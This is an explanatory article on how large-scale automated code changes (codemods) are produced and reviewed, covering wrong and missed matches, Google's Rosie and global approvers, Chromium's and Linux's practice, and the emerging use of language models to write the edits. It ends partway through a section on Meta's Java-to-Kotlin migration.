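# Reviewing the transformation instead of the output in large-scale automated code changes

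## What a large-scale code change is and how it is normally reviewed

A large-scale code change is a set of related edits to a body of software, too large to submit as a single change. According to Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on engineering practice at Google, common reasons for these changes include a new language standard, a changed library interface and a new compiler that rejects code the old one accepted. Google's infrastructure teams routinely have to change hundreds of thousands of references to an old name or pattern, and in the largest cases they have changed millions. An engineer writes a program to make the edits, and reviewers check the program, a few of its results and the outcome of automatic tests instead of reading every changed line.

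### How engineers review an ordinary change

A repository is a shared store of a project's source files and their full edit history. To change something, an engineer edits a private copy and then submits a commit, a bundle of edits that enters the repository as a unit. Reviewers read the commit as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, usually with a little of the surrounding code. *Expand DeprecatedLogWarn to check for Expr::Atrribute calls* (qdegraaf, 2023) has a typical diff. It extends one of the checks in Ruff, a program that checks Python code for faults, with 50 added and 11 removed lines across five files, which a colleague can read in one sitting.

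In code review, someone other than the author reads the diff, often before it enters the repository. Google has published an account of its process. The author uploads the change, automatic checks run on it, a reviewer comments, and the author revises until the reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Google asks for three kinds of approval, though one person often gives all three. A second engineer confirms that the code is correct and that others can understand it. A code owner, whose approval is necessary for changes to that part of the codebase, confirms that the change belongs there. Someone Google has certified in the programming language confirms that the style is right. Google recommends changes of about 200 lines, expects a first response within 24 working hours, and cares more about whether later engineers will understand the code than about whether the reviewer catches bugs.

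Continuous integration, a system that automatically builds the software and runs its tests on each proposed change, does much of the bug-catching. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the software and compares the result with an expected one. At Google, according to Wright, the system runs the tests for the edited files and for everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly.

All of this suits a change whose author thought about each line. A codemod, however, is a program that rewrites source code by fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output, and its author may never have looked at most of the lines it alters.

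### A small codemod and its two kinds of error

Python programs commonly record what they are doing through loggers, objects that the standard `logging` module provides. A logger has two methods for recording a warning, `warn` and `warning`, which do the same job. Python's developers deprecated `warn` in version 3.3, which means that they advise against it and may one day remove it, although Python's *Deprecations* gives no date. Suppose a company wants to replace the old method everywhere, and that one of its files contains these lines:

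```python
logger = logging.getLogger(__name__)
_LOG = logging.getLogger("audit")

logger.warn("disk almost full")
warnings.warn("use open_v2() instead", DeprecationWarning)
_LOG.warn("three failed logins")
```

The simplest codemod is a text substitution that turns every `.warn(` into `.warning(`. It repairs both logger calls but breaks the line between them, which calls `warn` from the separate `warnings` module. That function is the current, correct way to issue a warning, according to Debian's *warnings.rst*, a copy of the official documentation, and the module has no function called `warning`. Python looks the name up only when the program reaches that line, so the file still loads, everything else in it still works, and the error appears only when someone triggers the warning.

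Real tools have had this fault. Lightrun's *python-no-log-warn catches valid methods* reproduces a bug report, with replies from July 2019, about an automatic check for the deprecated logger method that also flagged `warnings.warn()`. The check only blocked the programmer's commit, but a codemod with the same pattern would have rewritten those valid calls.

One remedy is a narrower pattern, such as `logger.warn(`. A practitioner's guide, *Tips for large-scale codemods*, argues that three or four very specific patterns can handle the easiest 80 per cent of cases, after which the engineer repeats the process or fixes the rest by hand. But a text search matches characters without regard to the structure of the code. It also finds `logger.warn(` inside `blogger.warn(`, comments and quoted text, and it misses calls that have a space before the bracket or are split over two lines. More careful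 patterns fix some of these faults but become hard to read.

An abstract syntax tree removes the problem at its root. It is the tree that a parser, the component that works out the grammar of a program, builds from source code. Python ships a module for the purpose, and Python's *ast* describes its output as a tree of objects. In that tree, `logger.warn("disk almost full")` is a call. Below the call hang its argument, a string, and the function, which is the attribute `warn` of something named `logger`. Spacing and comments have gone. Programmers refer to the thing before the dot as the receiver, and a rule on the tree can test it directly:

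```python
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if (isinstance(node, ast.Call)
            and isinstance(node.func, ast.Attribute)
            and node.func.attr == "warn"
            and isinstance(node.func.value, ast.Name)
            and node.func.value.id == "logger"):
        node.func.attr = "warning"
```

(A production tool would change only that word in the original file, to keep the comments and layout.) The rule leaves `warnings.warn` alone because the receiver is named `warnings`. It also misses `_LOG.warn`, although `_LOG` is also a logger. It misses `self.logger.warn(...)`, a common form inside Python classes, because the receiver is an attribute of `self`, not a plain name.

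So a codemod can go wrong in two ways. It can edit code it should have left alone (a wrong match), as the text substitution did with `warnings.warn`, or miss code it should have edited (a missed match), as the tree rule did with `_LOG.warn`.

Reducing missed matches tends to increase wrong ones, and vice versa. Ruff has a rule that makes this edit. According to Astral's *logging-warn (G010)*, the rule accepts as a logger, among other things, any object whose name starts with `log` or ends with `logger` or `logging`, provided that the same file defines it. Users have to name loggers from other files in the settings. `_LOG` doesn't fit the pattern because it begins with an underscore, and a user whose company had loggers of that name asked for a remedy in a request listed on Good First Issue as *Make logger object name patterns configurable* (2024). An object called `login_form` with its own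 `warn` method does fit the pattern as Astral documents it, and would be a wrong match.

The engineer would really like to test whether the object is a logger, and its name is a stand-in for that. Some of that information is available elsewhere in the file. The test files that qdegraaf edited contain a bare call to `warn(...)` that Ruff must accept and another that it must flag. Ruff distinguishes them by tracing the name back to its origin and flags the call only if the name leads to `logging.warn`. This tracing has limits in Python because a variable can hold any type of object. Wright reports that code in languages with static types, which a compiler checks before the program runs, is much easier to change automatically because the tools have more information and can reject an invalid edit before any test runs.

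The two errors also differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. In this example, the wrong match breaks a line, while the missed match does no harm as long as Python keeps the old method. (In a migration that ends by deleting the old function, a missed match would also break the program.) A wrong match appears in the diff, where somebody might notice it, but a missed match leaves its line unchanged, so finding it takes another search, wider than the codemod's own. *Tips for large-scale codemods* suggests changing the old function to log every caller, then running the test suite to collect a list of the calls that the tests reach.

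### Why reading every line fails

Suppose the company has ten thousand of these calls. Each edit removes one line and adds one, so the full diff is 20,000 lines, or a hundred changes of the size Google recommends. Just reading the edits, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 28 hours.

Hours of review do not guarantee that the reviewer finds every error. Wright describes the review of large commits as tedious and error-prone, and even a good reviewer is likely to miss something. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the ten thousand edits are wrong matches and that the reviewer spots each one with a probability of 90 per cent, a generous figure for somebody on the second day of looking at the same substitution. The chance of catching all 20 is then about 12 per cent. Wrong matches are generally hard to spot because they look almost exactly like correct edits, and after thousands of correct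 edits the reviewer expects another.

Reading the output is also wasteful. The 20 faults probably share two or three causes, since a fixed rule produces the same fault wherever the same circumstances arise. A reviewer could find each cause in the seven lines of script.

The alternative is to check the script, a few of its results and the tests. For the logger example, a reviewer would first check which receivers the rule's conditions let through, then look at some edits, preferably not the first few in the list. Grouping ten thousand edited lines by receiver might reduce them to a dozen names, and the reviewer could open one or two cases of each. Under a rule as broad as Ruff's, `login_form` would stand out in that list but would be one line among thousands in the full diff. Running the tests then exposes a broken line only if some test executes it, and a call to `warnings.warn` is often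 in a branch for obsolete usage that few tests reach.

Some working habits make this kind of review easier. *Tips for large-scale codemods* advises engineers to put the full command in the commit title, so that the reviewer can judge the command and its result together, and never to mix hand edits into an automated commit. Google asks reviewers of machine-generated changes to raise only problems specific to their own code, because others have already reviewed the process behind the changes. A tool named Rosie splits the edits into pieces before they reach those reviewers and submits each piece separately.

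The safety of a simple script is easy to overstate. The software vendor Pixee labels its automated fix *Replace Deprecated `logging.warn`* "Merge Without Review" because it considers the change safe. That is reasonable for the replacement itself. Astral also describes the deprecated method and its replacement as functionally equivalent, which makes the edit behaviour-preserving, meaning that the program does the same thing afterwards. But the two are equivalent only where the receiver is a logger, and both errors in the example come from deciding which lines to edit.

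A script is not always worth writing. According to Wright, the rule of thumb at Google is that an engineer is better off learning the tools than editing by hand once a change needs 500 edits, though the threshold is much lower for people who make such changes often. The practitioner's guide puts the limit for manual changes at roughly 75 files, which one person can usually edit in an afternoon.

### Three ways to produce the edits

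The discussion so far has assumed that an engineer writes a codemod's rules and a program applies them. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to generate more of it on request, have added two other ways to make large-scale changes.

A direct model edit uses no rules. The model receives a file and an instruction, such as a request to replace the deprecated logger method, and writes the new code itself. This can help in the cases where a rule about names fails. A capable model can use the line `_LOG = logging.getLogger("audit")` at the top of the file to treat `_LOG` as a logger, even if nobody foresaw that name. But the reviewer no longer has a script to check. Ten thousand edits now come from many separate generations, and the model may handle one file perfectly and in the next reword a log message that nobody asked it to touch. This fault is neither a wrong match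 nor a missed match, since the model edited the right place but wrote the wrong thing there. The model may also write something different if it is run again on the same file.

In a model-written codemod, the model writes the rules once and is not used when the script runs. Like any other codemod, the script gives the same output each time. The reviewer again has a short program to read. That program may well have the same gap for `_LOG` that a human author would have left, or a stranger one, but the gap will be the same in every file.

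Reviewers can accept thousands of unread edits from a codemod, a script that rewrites code, because the rule that produced those edits also worked on the ones they read. Edits made directly by a language model don't come from such a rule, and if the model writes a codemod instead, the rule exists but no person wrote it. It is unclear how much of engineers' trust in scripts can carry over to language models.

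## How Google splits and submits a large-scale change

When Google's engineers use a script to change thousands of files, they follow a fixed procedure for getting the edits into the repository a little at a time. Wright divides the procedure into four phases with blurred boundaries: authorisation, creating the edits, managing the shards (the pieces into which Google's tool Rosie splits the edits), and cleanup.

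### Why the change cannot be a single commit

Renaming a function would ideally take a single commit, called an atomic change, so that the old and new names never have to work side by side. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) lists a developer's ability to change thousands of files in one operation among the advantages of keeping almost all of Google's code in one place. But Wright reports in a 2020 book that Google had long since given up such sweeping atomic changes. He observes that the largest possible atomic change gets smaller as the codebase and the number of engineers grow.

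One reason to split a large change is the version control system, the software that manages the repository. In most of these systems, a commit takes more work the more files it contains, and in a centralised system a very large commit can make everyone else wait.

Merge conflicts also get worse with size. If another engineer submits a new version of a file while the large change is waiting, the author of the large change has to update that file, sometimes by hand. Potvin and Levenberg's figures give an idea of the scale. In 2014 Google's engineers changed about 250,000 files a week in a repository with nine million source files, or roughly 0.56 per cent of them each working day. If those edits fell evenly across the repository, a 25-file change that spent one day in testing and review would have about a 13 per cent chance of containing a file that someone else had changed in the meantime.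 A 10,000-file change would contain about 56 such files, and more would go out of date while its author repaired those. (Real edits cluster in busy files, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

Splitting a change also makes test failures easier to trace. When a test fails on a change to 25 files, an engineer can usually find the cause quickly, but in a change to 10,000 files the search may be hopeless. Splitting means running many of the same tests again for each piece, which Google accepts because an engineer's time costs far more than the extra computing.

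Another drawback of splitting is that, for days or weeks, some of the code uses the new function while the rest uses the old one, and both have to work. Potvin and Levenberg describe the usual solution, which is to make a large backward-compatible change first and remove the old pattern in a smaller change at the end. This works well for the logger example from the previous section because Python still has both `warn` and `warning`, so engineers can submit the shards in any order. To rename a function of their own, engineers can temporarily keep the old name as a forwarding function that only calls the new one. Wright finds it hard to migrate code step by step in languages without such features. The developers of Go, a language that came out of Google, added some of them specifically to support large refactorings.

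### Authorisation

Most large-scale changes at Google come from the infrastructure teams that maintain the libraries everyone else uses. A central team has to learn how to make a change only once, whereas if every team updated its own code, each would have to learn the same unfamiliar task. According to Wright, a central team also recovers faster from errors because the errors tend to fall into a small set of categories that it can prepare for.

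The drawback is that one engineer can now make work for many others. When engineers made edits by hand, producing a change took about as much effort as reviewing it, which limited how much one person could send out. Better tools removed that limit. Potvin and Levenberg report that people made most of the commits to Google's repository until 2012, when the company moved to its own version control system. Automated commits began to grow after that, and by the time of their article, automated systems made 24,000 commits on a typical working day and people made 16,000.

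Rosie's shards contributed to that growth, and the teams that received them had to review a steady stream of simple edits. In 2013 Google adopted a formal review process to restrict Rosie to high-value changes, and commits through Rosie fell from 2013 to 2014. Potvin and Levenberg attribute the fall to the new process. That is plausible, but they do not report what kinds of changes disappeared, so it is hard to tell whether the process mostly stopped trivial edits or also discouraged useful ones.

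Wright describes a light process. The author writes a short document that explains the reason for the change, estimates how many shards it will produce and answers questions reviewers are likely to ask. The owners of the affected library give a "domain review". The proposal then goes to an email list of about a dozen experienced engineers, who discuss it and advise on how to proceed. They often tell the author to send every shard to one global approver, who can approve changes anywhere in the codebase, instead of to each team's code owners.

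The committee rarely rejects a change. It sometimes approves a whole family of related changes at once, and it can approve obvious ones without a full discussion. Occasionally it suggests that a cleanup isn't worth the effort, such as correcting a common typing error when the engineer has no way to stop people from making it again. Code owners who object to a change can appeal to the committee, although Wright reports that they seldom need to. His list of what goes into a proposal doesn't include the codemod, so the committee seems to decide mainly whether a change is worth making and who should review it, and the edits are checked later.

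### Creating the edits

An engineer first has to find the old code. Google's Kythe index records the links between parts of the codebase, so the engineer can look up every caller of a function without relying on a text search.

For C++, the engineer can then use ClangMR, which Wright, Jasper and colleagues (2013) describe in *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* as a combination of Clang, a C++ compiler, and MapReduce, Google's system for dividing a job among many machines and combining their results. ClangMR first collects the commands that compile every file in the repository, because the meaning of a C++ file depends on the compiler's settings and on the other files the compiler reads with it. Many machines then run a modified version of the compiler in parallel, each holding the abstract syntax trees for its share of the files in memory. Storing the trees for reuse would save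 little time, because Wright and colleagues found that compiling a file afresh was roughly as fast as reading its finished tree from distant storage.

Next, the machines compare the trees with the engineer's rules. Where a pattern matches, they emit an edit, an instruction to replace a particular piece of text, without changing the file yet. A final step merges the edits and applies them. Merging is needed because C++ source files share headers, which contain common declarations and are read again by the compiler for every source file that includes them, so a hundred machines may produce the same edit to one header. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, has a comparable tool. According to its guide, *Clang Tool Refactoring*, a run on one directory can also emit edits to headers in another.

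A ClangMR rule can use the types the compiler has already worked out, so it need not rely on an object's name to tell whether the object is a logger. It can also use a call's arguments. When Wright and colleagues replaced an error-prone string-splitting function with a better one, the rule used constant arguments in the old calls to write cleaner new ones. But a rule applies to only one source file and its headers at a time, so it cannot base an edit on something that appears only in another source file.

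According to the abstract of a Google talk reposted as *clang mapreduce* (2015), the system can compile, analyse and refactor the entire codebase in minutes. Even if that is a best case, generating the edits must take far less time than reviewing them. While the shards wait for review, other engineers change the same lines or copy the old pattern into new code. Wright recommends automating the generation as far as possible so that the author can rerun the codemod to bring the change up to date.

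Google's rule of thumb of 500 edits applies to tools like this one. The *Clang Transformer Tutorial* from LLVM, the project that develops Clang, estimates that automation becomes worthwhile somewhere between 100 and 500 files. Both figures are engineers' impressions, and a file can contain many edits, so they agree only roughly.

Whatever tool makes the edits, an automatic formatter tidies them in a separate pass. Changing `warn` to `warning` makes a line three characters longer, which may push it over the style guide's limit. Without a formatter, the codemod would need its own rules for breaking lines, or someone would have to fix the overlong ones by hand. Google wants generated code to look as if a person had written it, for the sake of reviewers and later readers. Wright believes that large-scale automated changes would never have become normal at Google without automatic formatting.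 He adds that this need motivated the original work on clang-format, a widely used C++ formatter.

### Operation RoseHub

In rare cases Google's tools cannot generate the whole change, and people divide the editing among themselves. Wright's example is Operation RoseHub, which the engineer Justine Tunney recounts in Google's *Operation Rosehub* (2017). The operation addressed a security flaw in Apache Commons Collections, a popular Java library. Many business applications send objects to one another over a network. An attacker could send such an application a message that made it run the attacker's commands if it merely had a vulnerable version of the library available.

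Large companies issued warnings about the flaw, but five months later a Google employee noticed that several prominent open-source projects still used the old versions. In March 2016 she began sending them pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or decline. The fix was usually a single line. Colleagues joined her, and the group grew to about 50 volunteers. They searched the public code on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and found 2,600 projects that referred directly to a vulnerable version. Rosie could have distributed the patches inside Google, but GitHub had no equivalent, so the volunteers sent them by hand over several weeks.

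That comes to 52 projects for each volunteer, and Tunney estimates that anyone could make such a change through GitHub's website in under a minute. Editing was therefore a small part of the job. The volunteers mainly lacked a way to deliver nearly identical edits to 2,600 separate projects.

Tunney's published search, like a codemod, can match files it shouldn't and miss files it should find. It looks for build files that mention the library and contain the version number 3.2.1 anywhere in the file. It would match a file in which that number belonged to another library, and it would miss a file that used version 3.1, which was also vulnerable. A volunteer who opened the wrongly matched file could see the mistake, but nobody would open the file that the search missed. Tunney does not report how many projects accepted the patch.

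### Sharding and submission

Once the edits exist, the author runs Rosie, a tool that splits the change along project boundaries and ownership rules. Google's code is a tree of directories, and files named OWNERS list the code owners for each part. Henderson (2017) explains in *Software Engineering at Google* that a directory normally inherits the owners of the one above it and that every subtree must have at least two owners.

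If the logger codemod edits 25 files in a payments directory and 15 in a maps directory, and the directories have different owners, Rosie would make at least two shards so that neither team has to review the other's code. Edits that work only together, such as those to a C++ header and its implementation file, have to stay in the same shard because each shard must be safe to submit without the others.

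Each shard is then tested, mailed to a reviewer and submitted independently. Thousands of shards arriving together would overload the test machines that all of Google's engineers share. Rosie therefore limits how many shards of a change can be outstanding at once, runs at a lower priority and adjusts to the load that the testing system can accept. Wright describes the limit as a way to protect the machines. It presumably also helps contain mistakes, because gradual submission gives people time to notice a fault before the last shards are submitted.

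An engineer making an ordinary change chooses the reviewers, with suggestions from a tool, and can avoid colleagues who are slow or possessive about their code, as Henderson points out. Nobody could do this by hand for thousands of shards, so Rosie reads the OWNERS files, weights each owner by how well they can probably review the shard, and sends it to the most suitable one. If that person does not respond, Rosie adds more reviewers automatically.

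Teams can set up their own checks to run before a change enters their part of the repository. These checks cause trouble for a change that crosses hundreds of teams. Rosie skips some of them, such as rules about how to word a change's description, and ignores failures that predate the change, leaving the team that owns the code to fix them. Wright regards uniform version control and project rules as a precondition for the method. Sweeping changes would be much harder in an organisation with several version control systems and different rules in each project.

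After the tests pass and a reviewer approves, Rosie commits the shard without further action from its author. Wright puts the total at thousands of changes a day.

### Cleanup

Engineers at Google define "done" differently for different changes. Some changes end when the old system is completely removed. Others cover only the most valuable uses and leave the rest to disappear gradually. Wright regrets that the systems engineers most want to disappear this way are the ones that survive.

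The team nearly always has to stop the old pattern from returning, because programmers copy the code around them. Google does this with Tricorder, its platform for automatic code checks, which flags any new use of a deprecated function during review. For the loggers, such a check would need to recognise the same receivers as the codemod does, and any gap in the codemod's rule would probably reappear in the check.

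When no uses remain, the team can delete the old function. Potvin and Levenberg argue that a single repository makes this safe because engineers can prove that they have moved every caller. Wright reports that Google's largest series of changes deleted more than a billion lines in three days, mostly from an obsolete part of the repository whose contents had moved elsewhere.

### The builders' evidence and recent changes

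Most of what is public about this procedure comes from people who built it or worked with its builders. Wright is one of ClangMR's creators, and Potvin and Levenberg thank him in their article as Google's "large-scale refactoring guru". Their accounts are good evidence of how the process works and what problems shaped it, but much weaker evidence that it is safe, because they don't give a failure rate.

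*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's effort to make software written for x86 processors run on Arm processors as well. Rosie generated 31,984 of the 38,156 commits, or 84 per cent, but these contained only 14 per cent of the changed lines, about three lines per commit. One of the main changes added a single line to the files that configure software releases.

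In one group of these changes, engineers had to roll back 1.8 per cent of the applications during early testing. The share dropped to 1 per cent after they fixed some bugs and to less than 0.8 per cent in the final phase. These rates are encouraging, but they count applications that had trouble on a new kind of processor, so they don't show how many edits were wrong. A codemod also has few chances to make a mistake when an edit adds one line of configuration.

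The procedure has changed little. Christopher and colleagues describe Rosie's splitting, testing and mailing much as Wright does. But they say that standard large-scale changes, which they call "fixed-function pipelines", cannot respond to unexpected errors. So they built an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, to repair failing builds and tests.

The larger change is in what writes the edits. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report that Google still uses its infrastructure for large-scale changes, but that fixed rules have not worked as well where the code varies a lot. To update a large set of old test files, they had a version of Gemini, Google's language model, rewrite each file. The existing system then split the results and sent them to the owners, much as before.

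Google's more recent statements emphasise speed. Google Cloud reports that cooperating agents migrated complex machine-learning models at YouTube 6.4 to 8 times faster than engineers could by hand, with expert review afterwards. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on a migration that agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Neither figure measures how many faults got through. Faster generation also puts more pressure on reviewers, who were already the bottleneck when Nikolov and colleagues updated the test files. That team limited how many changes it produced each week so that reviewers could keep up.

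## Global approvers and local code owners

Either the code owners of each directory review the shards of a large-scale change that touch their code, or one global approver approves all the shards. Review by code owners looks safer because people who know the code see every edit, and many engineers making their first large-scale change at Google assume it is the right choice.

Wright reports that owners often gave these changes only a cursory review because they trusted the infrastructure teams too much. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how many faults got through, but the finding is plausible. An owner typically receives a tiny edit that has already passed its tests, from a team that has sent many like it without trouble, so a careful reading would nearly always find nothing wrong.

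Google now sends a shard to local owners only when the review needs their knowledge of the code, not just their permission. A global approver reviews the rest. Owners can still question a shard, and the author has to answer them as in any other review. They cannot veto the wider change, but they can appeal to the committee. Wright attributes engineers' acceptance of this arrangement to a good list of answers to common questions and a solid record of past improvements, and that record is presumably also why owners stopped reading carefully.

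### How a global approver reviews

A global approver usually knows the language or library involved and discusses the change with its author beforehand, so they know what the edits should look like and how they might go wrong. They then use pattern-based tools to check every shard and automatically approve those that match the expected edit. The approver reads only the anomalies, which Wright attributes to merge conflicts and tool malfunctions.

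Wright does not describe the patterns themselves. For the logger example, a simple one could compare the removed and added lines in each shard:

```python
def expected(removed, added):
    return added == [
        re.sub(r"\blogger\.warn\(", "logger.warning(", line)
        for line in removed
    ]
```

The function applies the replacement to each removed line and approves the shard only if the results match the added lines exactly. If any line differs, the whole shard goes to the human.

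| What happened in the code | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| `logger.warn("disk almost full")` became `logger.warning("disk almost full")` | Approves the shard |
| The formatter split the longer line in two | Sends the shard to the human |
| The author fixed a merge conflict by hand and also reworded the message | Sends the shard to the human |
| A wrong match turned `warnings.warn(...)` into `warnings.warning(...)` | Sends the shard to the human |
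| `logger` was the company's own object, with a `warn` method but no `warning` method | Approves the shard, wrongly |
| The codemod missed `_LOG.warn(...)` | Never sees the line |

The split lines would probably be the most common anomaly, and all of those edits are correct. The approver could avoid reading them by comparing abstract syntax trees instead of text, but would then also miss deleted comments.

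The last two rows are harder to fix. The filter checks that an edit has the expected form, but not that it belongs there. If the approver copies the codemod's own conditions into the filter, the filter will accept every wrong match. A narrower filter is more useful. If a rule as broad as Ruff's wrongly matches `login_form`, a filter that accepts only `logger` would send that edit to the human. The approver's expertise also matters, because someone who knows the company's libraries may remember another class whose instances programmers call `logger`.

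The method saves the most time when nearly every edit is uniform. In 2025 a Chromium engineer wanted to rename a namespace, a prefix that groups related code, throughout the browser. In the replies to Murphy (2025), *Advise requested*, one colleague said that a refactoring without manual changes should get global approval more easily. Another offered a script that, by his estimate, does 99.9 per cent of such a job and leaves a few fixes to make by hand. An approver would need to read only those fixes.

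### Chromium's written policy

Google's policy is internal, but Chromium publishes one that it copied heavily from Google's. Chromium's policy grew out of an earlier practice in which authors could mark a change "TBR" ("to be reviewed"), submit it at once, and name owners who could look at it later. For a mechanical change, the rules told authors to name an owner of every affected directory. Charette (2018), in *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, called this pointless when a renamed method affected 50 owners who had practically no say. A colleague who had corrected one line in about 350 files agreed that adding the owners had been of no value. Charette proposed that the owner of the renamed code should also approve the side effects, while any edit that changed what the code meant would still go to the individual owners. Chromium adopted the proposal within five days.

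One engineer in that discussion disliked using TBR because people reading the record would think a review was still to come when nobody intended one. Chromium ended the practice in March 2021. According to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*, authors could no longer approve their own changes or bypass the owners, and large refactorings got a separate process.

Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* requires a proposal for any refactoring that splits into at least 30 child changes, which Google calls shards. A domain reviewer, an expert on the technical direction of the change, must approve the proposal but doesn't check the code. Chromium wants the consent of anyone who might later demand that the author undo the whole change. The proposal then goes to a review committee, which usually responds within two days. The committee seldom rejects a change for having too little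 benefit and mostly checks that the documentation is good enough for the hundreds of engineers who may receive a piece of the change. Authors can also use this process to request global approval for a safe or trivial change of any size.

If the committee grants global approval, the author can override the owners until the change is finished. A second person, who can be any colleague or contributor, still has to approve each child change, but may approve the whole set with one command after spot-checking some of the edits. Changes that the committee considers too risky or controversial for global approval go to the local owners. An owner needs a good reason to refuse one, and Chromium advises owners not to object merely because they would have done it differently.

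This is a weaker check than the one Wright describes, because the author holds the override and the second reviewer needn't be an expert. Spot checks will probably miss a fault that affects one edit in 500, whereas a filter compares every edit. Chromium relies more on choosing safe changes and keeping each one uniform. Chromium's *ChromeOS LSC Workflow*, which covers the related operating system, tells reviewers to reject child changes that contain unnecessary edits, such as new formatting on unrelated lines. If an unrelated edit is unavoidable, the owners of that file have to review it.

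Chromium also has a bot, Rubber Stamper, that can replace the second reviewer for a few kinds of change. According to Chromium's *Code Reviews*, these include translation files and clean reverts, which exactly undo an earlier change. The bot never gives the owners' approval, because anyone could then silently undo a security fix without involving another person. The danger was apparently real, since the developers removed the bot's power to override owners in December 2020, in a commit titled *Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole*. A clean revert is entirely predictable and would pass any filter on its form, but it can still do harm.

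### What local owners know

Owners may know things about their code that no pattern captures. Bottomley (2021) argued that even trivial patches to Linux's storage drivers can introduce bugs that stay hidden for a long time, particularly in older drivers. He was writing just after a scandal over patches from the University of Minnesota, and he concluded that no patch is truly trivial and all need review. His subsystem had long refused trivial patches to drivers that had a maintainer.

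Wright reports that Google's committee has also rejected a proposal to convert every `NULL` in the company's C++ code to the newer `nullptr`. Every shard would have matched a simple pattern, but the committee considered the change dangerous. Wright doesn't explain the danger, but in C++ `NULL` can behave like a number as well as an empty pointer, so the replacement can change which of two functions with the same name the compiler chooses.

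An expert is more likely than a local owner to know about a trap like that, because it is a property of the language and the owner of one directory may never have encountered it. The owner is more likely to know that a particular driver depends on unusual timing or that its tests don't cover the hardware people use. Neither kind of reviewer can fully replace the other, but in a mechanical change most of the likely faults come from the rule, and the expert is more likely to find those.

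Engineers may object to a large-scale change even when every edit is correct. Kasting (2024), in *Minimizing negative impacts of mass reformat*, proposed reformatting all of Chromium at once, partly because small formatting edits kept cluttering other people's changes. Several engineers replied that they use `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to learn why old code looks the way it does. After a mass reformat, the command would show the formatting commit instead of the earlier one that explained the code. Kasting had arranged for `git blame` to skip such commits on an engineer's own machine, but Chromium's code search website would still show them. Sending the shards to their owners would have been a poor way to discover this problem, since each shard is harmless and the harm comes from all of them together. The engineers raised it because Kasting asked everyone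 before he started.

### Projects without a global approver

The Linux kernel has no formal global approver, so a change across many subsystems normally needs the cooperation of each subsystem's maintainer. Perches (2017), in *Maintainer's Summit Agenda Planning*, complained that even patches sent to every subsystem at once are often only partly applied, and he wanted a preferred way to get scripted patches into the whole kernel. In another message in the same discussion, a developer described maintainers who took one patch out of the middle of a series when they had been asked only to agree to it.

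In *Developing across multiple areas of the kernel*, Torvalds (2017) said that he accepts scripted cleanups across subsystems himself and doesn't mind receiving just the script, which makes it obvious that the change is scripted. But he generally considers this a last option. Carvalho Chehab (2021) suggested a compromise for changes to an interface that many subsystems use, in which all patches go in together and each maintainer reviews only their own part.

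Lawall, who sends such patches to maintainers, hypothesized that tree-wide changes typically affect code that nobody feels strong ownership of. If she is right, the case for local review is weakest for the code Bottomley worries about most, the old drivers where bugs stay hidden longest. Many of those drivers probably have no attentive owner, and sending their shards to a nominal one would add little.

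Fedora, a version of Linux that volunteers assemble from thousands of software packages, has a trusted group called provenpackagers. Fedora's *Policy for provenpackagers* lets them commit changes to packages they don't maintain, with some exceptions, though they should try to contact the owners first. Provenpackagers resemble global approvers, but they also make the edits they have the authority to submit.

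Fedora's volunteers have argued about how much notice owners deserve. In *The ProvenPackager rubric needs more formality*, one of them objected that a stricter rule on contacting maintainers would amount to a ban on mass changes, because editing a thousand packages would require hundreds of hours of mostly pointless correspondence. Another replied that the proposal only asked people to document the change and try to notify the maintainer. Fedora's *Mass package changes* avoids some of this correspondence by asking authors to gain consensus on the developers' mailing list first, which takes one message instead of one per package.

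### When each edit has its own wording

A pattern filter depends on knowing the correct result in advance. A codemod supplies that, whether a person or a model wrote it. A direct model edit often does not. Suppose a model has to update this line:

```python
logger.warn("disk almost full: %s" % path)
```

An edit may change only the method's name, or it may also pass `path` as a separate argument or turn the message into an f-string, Python's newer way of putting values into text. All three versions normally log the same message, but the filter above accepts only the first. The approver could loosen the filter to accept any new line that calls `logger.warning(`, but then it would also accept a message that says the disk is almost empty.

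The method tolerates less variation when the shards are larger. Suppose the ten thousand edits go out in 400 shards of 25, and each edit departs from the pattern independently. If one edit in a thousand departs from it, the filter approves about 98 per cent of the shards and leaves ten for the human. If one in ten does, the filter approves only 7 per cent and leaves about 370. Most edits in those shards would be fine, but the approver would have to read them to find out. Smaller shards would help. A stricter instruction to the model would also help, as long as the task has one right answer that someone can write down.

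Many of the tasks people give to models can't be reduced to a rule that one expert could approve, which is why people didn't use a codemod. One expert can't read all the output, so the review tends to go back to many local reviewers. An identifier migration at Google had 306 of these reviewers, and some pull requests at Bloomberg were left without a decision. Meta's RADAR system approves some changes automatically after estimating their risk.

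## Codemods at Meta, batch changes in Sourcegraph and semantic patches in Linux

A global approver at Google knows the rule behind a large-scale change and can compare every shard with it. Reviewers at Meta usually see the diff without the program that produced it. So do people who receive a pull request from Batch Changes, a product of the code search company Sourcegraph, unless the author copies the script into the description. Linux kernel developers often see both the rule and the diff, because authors put the rule in the commit message.

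### Meta's codemods and the move to Kotlin

Facebook (now Meta) had an early tool called codemod, which searched for a text pattern and showed the engineer each match as a small diff to accept, reject or edit. Whoever ran the tool therefore read every edit. A later tool, jscodeshift, applies a rule to the syntax trees of many JavaScript files without pausing for approval of each edit. Instagram, which Meta owns, built a similar library for Python called LibCST. Its syntax trees keep spaces and comments, so a codemod can write the rest of each file back unchanged. With tools like these, other people read the edits instead of the author.

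Meta's largest published example is its translation of Android code from Java to Kotlin, two programming languages that can be used together in one app. Meta has preferred Kotlin for new Android code since 2020, according to its paper *Translating Java to Kotlin at scale* (2024). Its engineers then decided to translate roughly ten million lines of existing Java, partly because developers prefer Kotlin and because code that mixes the two languages takes longest to compile.

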